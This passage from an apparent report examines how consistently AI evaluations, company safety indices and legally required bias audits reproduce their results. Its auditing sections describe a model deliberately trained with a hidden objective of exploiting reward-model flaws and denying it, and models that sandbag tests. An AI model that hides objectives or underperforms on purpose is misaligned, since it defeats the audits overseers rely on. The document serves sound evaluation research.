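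*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Being listed as a participant therefore doesn't mean that a country replicated the results. Australia and Japan reran the Chinese and Japanese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, but their sections of the report don't compare the new scores with Singapore's.

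Because different annotators judged the replies in each language, a difference between languages could come from the model or from the annotators. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the replies. Some of the rest came from the annotators. For example, the model gave similar answers in English and French about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

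The third exercise, in 2025, had two halves. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Singapore again ran the main tests in the first half, which covered fraud and leaks of private information by AI agents. The Canadian and French sections use the same set of results, but the English pass rate for the same model is 57% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French one. Seah, Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. There were 156 tasks per language, so leaving out eight as impossible to judge would raise 57% to 60%.

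In the second half, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, with the same tools, text limit and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each then changed different settings. The main report pools the results and doesn't give each institute's baseline score, so readers can't tell how closely the three sets of results matched before the settings were changed.

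The exercise does show how much results vary when one team repeats a test. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 45. An auditor who tried each puzzle once could get a different result on about half of them by repeating the test. Averages over all the puzzles were steadier, and the uncertainty shrank little after about five attempts.

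Most of the settings mattered less than the 2024 pilot might suggest. Doubling the limit on text produced almost no extra successes, and small changes to the prompt or the tools had no significant effect. A higher temperature worsened the results of one of the two models, although the report's analysis and summary differ on which one.

Faults in the test itself were a bigger concern. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around them. But every institute used the same puzzles, so they could all have underestimated the models by similar amounts and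 taken their agreement as reassurance.

### The same tasks on two separately built systems

The most recent of these exercises comes closest to a proper comparison between laboratories. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested three unnamed models on 12 office tasks, six written by each institute. In one task, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and circulate a summary of the previous meeting without revealing that its own company is considering suing.

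Each institute ran every model ten times on every task, using the same judge model and the same yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained a password. But they built their testing software separately. Singapore used imitation or locally installed tools, while Korea connected some tasks to live services. Another AI model played the user. In Singapore's version it talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to use a special tool to reach it.

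The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Written by Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Written by Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Written by Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
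| Written by Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Each figure comes from about 60 runs, so chance alone could produce gaps of roughly 13 to 17 points. Five of the six gaps are under 5 points, which is consistent with the institutes having measured the same thing. The 23-point gap for Model B is harder to attribute to chance.

That gap is almost entirely in how often Model B did the work correctly. On Singapore's tasks, it did so in 35 of Singapore's runs but only 21 of Korea's, while it handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. The two teams would therefore have agreed on whether Model B leaks data on these tasks, but not on whether it does them correctly.

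The order of the models changed too. On Singapore's tasks, Model B had the highest share of fully correct runs in Singapore's tests and the lowest in Korea's. It met the highest share of individual criteria in both. A run that misses one criterion is not fully correct, so the share of fully correct runs is more sensitive to small differences in how a team builds its test.

Some of the remaining differences come from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. On the Korean tasks, Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs because the agent had not finished within the limit, while all of Korea's runs finished. If Singapore had counted those 17 as failures, Model A would have fully succeeded in 12 of 60 runs at both institutes, Model B in 20 in Singapore and 19 in Korea, and Model C in 10 in Singapore and 11 in Korea. These totals are very close for two separately built systems, although the failures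 themselves may still differ.

Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never got far enough to violate it, for example if it never wrote the email in which it could have leaked something. Even then, the judge model's verdicts sometimes differed from people's. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software problems without revealing sensitive details, but it read only their titles. The judge model gave it credit for safety, while the human reviewer thought the run had not tested its safety.

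Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the large gap for Model B, because the tools, the simulated user and the limits all differed at once. They deliberately let all three differ to see the same tasks under different conditions. To find the cause, the institutes could now swap one component at a time, starting with the simulated user.

The international network has since finished its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to produce a model's outputs and the criteria used to score them. The Singaporean and Korean results are a good reason to specify tools, simulated users and the handling of unfinished runs just as carefully.

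### What a known answer adds

None of these exercises could show which team was right about a model's safety, because nobody knew how often the model would leak data in real use. In a blind auditing exercise, organisers avoid this difficulty by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe one such exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. Its hidden objective was, in effect, to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

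Four teams who didn't know about the objective or the training had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, as well as talk to it, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

This fits the idea that deeper access leads to better audits, but four teams are too few to prove it. If one team had been certain to fail for a reason unrelated to access, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. A success rate of three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

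Knowing the answer still let the organisers check whether the teams were right, which no agreement statistic can show. If all four teams had been limited to sending messages and had found nothing, the organisers would have known that all four were wrong. In the actual exercise, the teams disagreed, and the organisers knew that three were right without relying on a majority vote.

A good exercise also needs models with nothing planted in them. If every model has a hidden objective, an auditor who always reports one gets a perfect record. False alarms matter a great deal when real problems are rare. Suppose auditors detect 75% of hidden objectives and wrongly report one in 10% of normal models. If 5% of models have a hidden objective, only about 28% of the hidden objectives auditors report will be real.

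*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same approach to models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. Known answers are especially useful here because a model that hides an ability can fail a test in the same way as one that lacks it. Several teams could repeat a test many times and agree that a model can't do something when it can.

### Are planted problems like real ones?

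The objective in Anthropic's exercise was easier to find than many real problems would be, at least for teams with access to the training data. The trainers had taught it with documents that described the flaws to exploit, which a team could search for. A real fault might come from many small influences during training, with no document that describes it. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, and probably searched harder than an auditor who expects to find nothing.

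In other ways, planted problems can be harder to find than real ones. Organisers can train a model to deny its objective, while many real faults are not hidden. For example, nobody had concealed the bug that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system, so finding it only took someone with access looking in the right place.

If an auditor misses a planted problem that was no better hidden than a real one would be, that is a clear warning about the auditor's methods. Finding the problem is weaker evidence that the methods are sound, because they might not work on a fault that nobody designed.

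Organisers could make the test more realistic by using real faults that someone has already found and fixed. For example, they could give a new team a copy of Anthropic's monitoring system from before METR's visit and see whether the team finds the same bug. The same material could later help to check whether auditors are competent. But the test would include only faults that at least one auditor had found, so it would probably make auditors look better than they are.

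## Expert panels and indices that grade AI companies

Organisations that grade AI companies have no right answer to check their grades against, because nobody can plant a known fault in a whole company the way researchers can in a model. These organisations also usually have to work from whatever the companies publish.

Three prominent efforts grade AI companies in different ways. In the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a team of academics counts what companies disclose. SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Several companies appear in more than one of these, so comparing the rankings shows roughly how much a company's position depends on who graded it.

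### How seven experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral. The institute chose them for their models' capability and their continued investment, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

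Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The staff searched public material up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, mostly about whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. Five companies replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

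Seven experts in AI research and governance received the same evidence. Each graded every company, but only in the domains that suited their expertise, using letters from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They had a written scale of absolute standards but no fixed weights for the indicators, so two experts could agree on every fact and still give different grades.

The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counted as much as one with ten. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

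The overall letter grades are less precise than they look. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B-, but the scorecard rounds down to a C+. Under the same rule, OpenAI gets a C because it is 0.02 points short of a C+, yet the report's text gives it a C+. If four experts graded a domain, and one of them had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its domain score would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+.

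### What the averages conceal

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential and publishes averages without any measure of spread, so nobody outside can calculate the panel's inter-rater reliability. A domain score of 2.0 from five experts could mean five Cs, or two As, a C and two Fs. Readers can't tell whether a different panel would have put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, or whether the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reflects a real difference.

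The experts disagreed in their published comments. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The comments don't show how much the experts' grades differed as a result. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

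Comparisons between domains are especially doubtful because different experts graded different domains. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+ in it. That may well be fair, but the grades could also be low because the strictest experts graded that domain. Comparing companies within a domain avoids this problem as long as each expert graded all nine companies.

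Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Between the last two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. But xAI had also stopped answering the survey, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert was new to the panel. Readers can't tell from the published averages how much each of these contributed to the fall.

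Confidentiality may help the experts grade companies frankly. The institute could maintain it and still publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain.

### Indices built from many small scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower questions, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets a point for each item it adequately discloses, such as the computing power used for its model's final training run.

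Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. For the other six, the team searched the public record and had an AI agent do the same search separately. For a typical company, the agent found more relevant information on 13 indicators and the people found more on eight, so the evidence differed noticeably on about a fifth of the indicators. The team combined the useful findings from both searches.

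Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. The paper doesn't report a chance-corrected statistic, but by a rough estimate from its figures, kappa is about 0.75. Companies averaged about 31% of the available points at this stage, so two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about 57% of the pairs.

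Each company then had a week to start contesting its scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points to 40.7. Nearly a quarter of the final points came from this stage. The exchange must have caught some evidence that the team had missed, but it also favours companies with the staff and the will to take part.

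The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others, although Anthropic came fourth without writing one. More open companies are probably more willing to write a report, so the difference in averages doesn't prove that taking part raised their scores.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 17 points lower than in 2024, but companies may not have become that much more secretive. Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports had also fallen, from 74% to 30%.

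SaferAI's ratings are narrower still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone. It uses 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the framework states how much risk the company will accept. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and a promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

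Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score only 51%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers describe them as aspirational.

One researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the assessment, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Nobody independently scored the frameworks a second time, so there is no agreement statistic. However, the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so an outsider could rescore them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

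### How closely the rankings match

The table ranks only the companies scored by the AI Safety Index and at least one of the other two. A dash means the company was not scored.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | – |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 5 |
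| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | – |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | – |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. The correlation is 0.90 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, which have only five companies in common, and 0.54 between the Transparency Index and SaferAI, which have six in common, including Amazon.

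These samples are very small. A rough 95% interval for the 0.79 correlation runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1, and the other two correlations are even less certain. Near-ties also affect the result. DeepSeek beat Meta by a single point in the Transparency Index, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation from 0.79 to 0.86.

The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index agree mainly on which companies lead. Both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places. Among the other five companies, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.20. Both rank Anthropic above Mistral, for example, but they disagree on whether DeepSeek or xAI ranks higher.

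The two assessments are also not fully independent, which weakens the correlation of 0.90 as evidence of agreement. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, though the Institute's own experts gave the grades.

The assessments were also made at different times, so some differences in rank may reflect changes in the companies. The Transparency Index covers the models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, more than a year before the institute's panel began grading. SaferAI assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. The institute's panel saw the replacement and criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development.

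### Scope, measurement and weight

Financial researchers have studied the same problem with more data. Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. An earlier version covered five agencies, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan.

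Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' different indicators into one common set of categories, then divided the disagreement into three parts. Berg (2022) explains in *ESG Measurement and Impact* that scope is which attributes an agency includes, measurement is how it measures them, and weight is how it combines the results. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. In the terms used earlier for audits, measurement covers both gathering the evidence and scoring it.

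Some of the clearest differences between the AI rankings come from what each one covers. Google beat OpenAI in the Transparency Index, although OpenAI got seven of the ten points for disclosing risks and mitigations and Google got three. Google made up the difference partly on model inputs such as training data and computing power, where OpenAI got at most three of 34 points. The AI Safety Index has no indicators for training data or computing power.

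DeepSeek's fourth place has a similar explanation. It disclosed a lot about its model and the computing power behind it, but scored zero for disclosing how people use the model and how it monitors the model after release. Disclosing technical details helps researchers but does little for a company's grade in a safety index.

Differences in measurement more likely explain the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta ahead by one percentage point, while the institute's experts rated Google DeepMind higher, even in the domain that uses SaferAI's indicators. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies more on vague wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The experts may have cared less about wording, weighted the four indicators differently, or read newer versions of the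 frameworks. Without the experts' scores on each indicator, nobody can tell which of these explanations apply.

The institute's panel graded Google DeepMind above Meta in all six domains, so no reweighting of the domains would reverse their order. SaferAI's ranking of the two is more sensitive to weighting. It weights its four parts equally, but if the part on treating risks counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, 21.6% to 21.0%.

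The ESG percentages don't apply to AI. The financial researchers could compare agencies category by category, but the AI Safety Index publishes no scores below the domain level, and the AI rankings have very few companies in common. Differences in scope probably cause a larger share of the disagreement between AI rankings than between ESG ratings, because the makers of the AI rankings set out to grade different things.

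The comparison holds better for the halo effect that Berg and colleagues also found, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. A similar effect may have inflated the scores in the bank's comparison of AI platforms, where Cronbach's alpha, the statistic used to look for it, was 0.98. For the AI Safety Index, alpha is about 0.97 when calculated from the published letter grades for each domain. Real differences between the companies could again explain the high value, but so could a halo effect, because the experts knew which company they were grading.

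Like ESG ratings, AI safety grades also have no single outcome to test them against, whereas credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default. In a later article with the same title, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they lack such an outcome.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns, even though raters disagree. They oppose standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

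### Do the grades reward disclosure more than safety?

A careful company that publishes little could get a worse grade than a careless one that publicizes itself well. This objection applies to some degree to all three, since Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that even the expert panel relied largely on public material. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, a domain based partly on outside tests of their models, but an F for risk assessment. Either company could have got that F even if it had assessed its risks thoroughly in private.

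Parts of the AI Safety Index reward participation directly. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could do neither and still run its models safely.

The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It says it chose indicators where it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out some important ones, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also used journalism, lawsuits and outside benchmarks, which companies control less easily than their own reports. The institute wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, and the prospect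 of a better grade gives companies a reason to publish more.

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should document these practices publicly, because outsiders should be able to hold companies to their frameworks. A low score therefore reflects a real failing in the document, whatever the company does in private. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Transparency Index, since Wan and colleagues set out to measure disclosure, except when readers treat a high score as evidence of safety.

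These replies justify grading companies on whether outsiders can check their conduct, but not treating the grades as a ranking of product safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The published grades offer a limited test of whether disclosure is related to safety. Across the nine companies, the grades for information sharing and current harms have a rank correlation of about 0.8. More open companies may cause less harm, but the same panel graded both domains, and an overall impression of each company could have influenced both grades. The current harms domain also includes some company policies, so its grades don't reflect outcomes alone.

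Giving too much credit for promises is probably a worse error than giving too little for private good practice. A careful company can correct a low grade by publishing what it already does, but a company that makes empty promises can keep a high grade until someone checks them. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results. Their own method scores only the framework, so it would not detect this.

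The AI Safety Index's experts see a company's record as well as its policies, so they can catch some broken promises. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it.

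## Audits required by law and what re-checks of them found

A company can ignore a poor grade in an index, but it may be fined for skipping a legally required audit. Experiments rarely reproduce the conditions of these audits, in which the company has something to lose, the auditor may want to be hired again, and the data can be hard to get. A company normally pays only one auditor at a time, so two auditors hardly ever examine the same system. The closest thing to a second opinion comes from New York, where a state office re-examined companies that the city had already reviewed.

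### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

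The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the group selected most often}}$$

If 400 men and 200 women apply for jobs and the tool puts forward 120 men (30%) and 42 women (21%), the impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. This means a woman was 70% as likely as a man to be put forward. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

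When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates.

Federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. Lam and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an employer complies by having had an audit within the past year and posting the summary. An employer that does both has met this part of the law even if its ratio is 0.70. Because the law requires no verdict, auditors can't disagree about one, but they can still arrive at different ratios for the same tool.

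### One tool, several ratios

One reason is that auditors can define success differently. If the employer in the example eventually hired 20 of the men (5%) and nine of the women (4.5%), the ratio for hiring would be 0.90, well above 0.70. But the hiring ratio partly reflects what human interviewers did after the tool had finished, so 0.70 is a better measure of the tool. Lam and colleagues would have the employer justify its choice and the auditor judge whether it was appropriate.

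Using the median can also hide unequal outcomes. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 60 scorers, and these are 48 men and 12 women, then 12% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview. The ratio of interview rates is 0.50, but an auditor who followed the standard calculation would report 1.00.

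The city's rules also let an auditor leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratio calculation, as long as the summary gives the reason and the group's figures. If a group of ten people has the highest selection rate, 50%, then a much larger group with a rate of 30% has an impact ratio of 0.60. If the auditor leaves out the ten people and 30% becomes the highest rate, the larger group's ratio rises to 1.00. Either choice is defensible, since a rate based on ten people is very unreliable.

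The auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. If the tool's other customers together select 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, the combined ratio is 0.96. An employer that contributed its own data may rely on this audit, although readers can learn almost nothing from the published figure about how the tool works at that employer.

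The law also does not require a test of whether chance could explain the result. In the first example, if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the one between 30% and 21% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Suppose a second tool assessed 40 men and 20 women and selected 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Its ratio would be worse, at 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Publishing only the ratios would make the second tool look worse than the first, on much weaker evidence.

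### A fuller audit of the same law

Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that has sold audits under this law since 2022. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against published criteria that it must meet in full. The auditor first learns what the system is and how the audited company uses it. That company then submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.

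Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, perhaps by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall outcome, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

Their version for Local Law 144 has 14 criteria. Eight concern the impact ratios, including how the company chose its data and whether the differences are statistically significant. Three concern governance, such as whether someone is accountable for bias and carries out that duty. The last three require the company to have assessed the tool's risks.

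Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the law explicitly requires only the statistical analysis. They added the other criteria because they think numbers alone miss important causes of bias. For example, a hiring tool may list candidates over several pages, and recruiters may mostly contact people on the first page. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment can ask whether the impact ratio accounts for it.

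This seems a better way to find discrimination than calculating ratios alone, but it also makes auditors more likely to differ. An employer with correct calculations but nobody in charge of bias would fail BABL's audit, while another auditor could complete a lawful audit without asking who was in charge.

The criteria also differ in how much judgement they need. Lam and colleagues want conditions that let an auditor reach an "unambiguous opinion". An auditor can do so on whether the company has disclosed its impact ratios, but not on whether it has shown "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks". Lam and colleagues give no figures on how often two of their auditors reach the same finding, and say that auditors currently learn to make such judgements largely on the job.

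They also acknowledge that little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass in order to win customers, and that a firm takes a business risk if it follows stricter independence rules than the law requires. They have an interest in saying so because they sell a demanding audit, but the incentive is real. An employer can comply with the law using either BABL's 14 criteria or a cheaper set of ratios.

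### Why there are few audits to compare

In the first months of New York City's audit law, Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) found few audits in an informal search covering the city's 20 largest employers and companies that auditors listed as clients. In a larger study, *Null Compliance* by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

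The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some won't have used such a tool. Others may have used one but decided that it fell outside the legal definition, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

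The published ratios also may not represent hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is out of scope, or to stop using it before anyone publishes the result. The fines may not outweigh the embarrassment of publishing a bad ratio, since the fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day for later ones.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that build the tools. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four kinds of auditor offering different services. The interviews suggest that employers were buying quite different things under the name "bias audit", though 16 interviews can't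 show how common each practice is.

### One problem or at least seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It reviewed what 32 companies had posted and found one instance of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential instances. In December 2025, the Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

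This is a rare case of two official reviewers examining the same companies under the same law. The published counts aren't enough to calculate their agreement, because one company can have several problems. Suppose the company the city flagged was among those with the 17 problems. If the problems were at 17 different companies, the reviewers would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06. If they were at only five companies, the reviewers would have agreed on 28, and kappa would be about 0.30. Agreement on which companies had a problem would be low in both cases.

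The Comptroller may have been wrong about some of the 17 instances, which were only potential violations, and an office auditing an enforcer has reason to look hard for what the enforcer missed. Still, it attributed the difference mostly to procedure. DLA Piper reports that city staff had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

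Both reviewers read public summaries, and neither tested a hiring tool. The comparison therefore shows how much two public bodies can differ in judging whether a company's disclosures comply, but not how much two auditors would differ in calculating an impact ratio from the same data. It also weakens the idea, suggested by some studies of human raters, that people will agree if they only have to check what a document contains.

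Complaints from job applicants could have prompted the city to take a second look, but few would have reached the department responsible. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached that department.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting says it expects stronger and more structured enforcement, though DCI sells bias audits and benefits when employers expect this. Having two teams independently apply the new procedures to the same 32 companies would be an inexpensive test of whether they work. The city has separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *A Local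 Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), but that study does not cover the quality of the audits.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has more demanding audit rules. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's legal duties, such as removing illegal content, explaining how its recommendation algorithms work, and assessing the risks its service creates for society.

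The auditor must reach one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Local Law 144, by contrast, requires the auditor to report figures but not to give an opinion. The auditor also gives a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This is the minimum rule described earlier, so a disagreement about one duty can reverse the overall opinion.

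Many of the duties leave room for auditors to reach different conclusions. For example, platforms that children can use must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Suppose a platform sets every teenager's account to private but relies on users to state their own age. One auditor might accept this because the setting works as described, while another might reject it because a 12-year-old can avoid the setting by claiming to be 30.

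The auditor also chooses how to test each duty. Under the detailed rules for these audits, the auditor first estimates three risks: the chance that the platform would break the duty if it took no precautions (inherent risk), the chance that the platform's own checks would miss this (control risk), and the chance that the auditor would miss it too (detection risk). Auditors who disagree about how good the platform's checks are may therefore see different evidence, because one who trusts the checks may examine a small sample of decisions while one who doesn't may examine thousands.

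Platforms also give the auditor the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. These benchmarks help make a vague duty testable, but an auditor who adopts them is partly checking whether the platform meets its own interpretation of the law.

Platforms must publish the reports but can remove confidential material. Readers can compare how different firms interpreted the same duty, which is impossible with most private audits. But if one firm gives platform A a positive conclusion and another gives platform B a negative one, the difference may come from the platforms rather than the auditors. Comparing reports on the same platform before and after it changes auditor would help, though the platform may also have changed. Having two firms audit the same few duties at one platform, in the same year and with the same access, would properly separate the two explanations.

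The Act directly addresses some of the commercial pressures that worry Lam and colleagues, although the platform still chooses its auditor. An auditing firm can't have sold related non-audit services to the platform in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor couldn't examine something or reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond to the recommendations or to justify not following them.

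### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. This resembles an audit, but in many cases the developer's own staff carry it out. Notified bodies, which are organisations approved by a national authority, carry out the outside assessments.

| Kind of system | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer can do it after fully applying official European standards; otherwise a notified body must |
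| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits | The developer |
| AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the existing law for that product requires, often a notified body |

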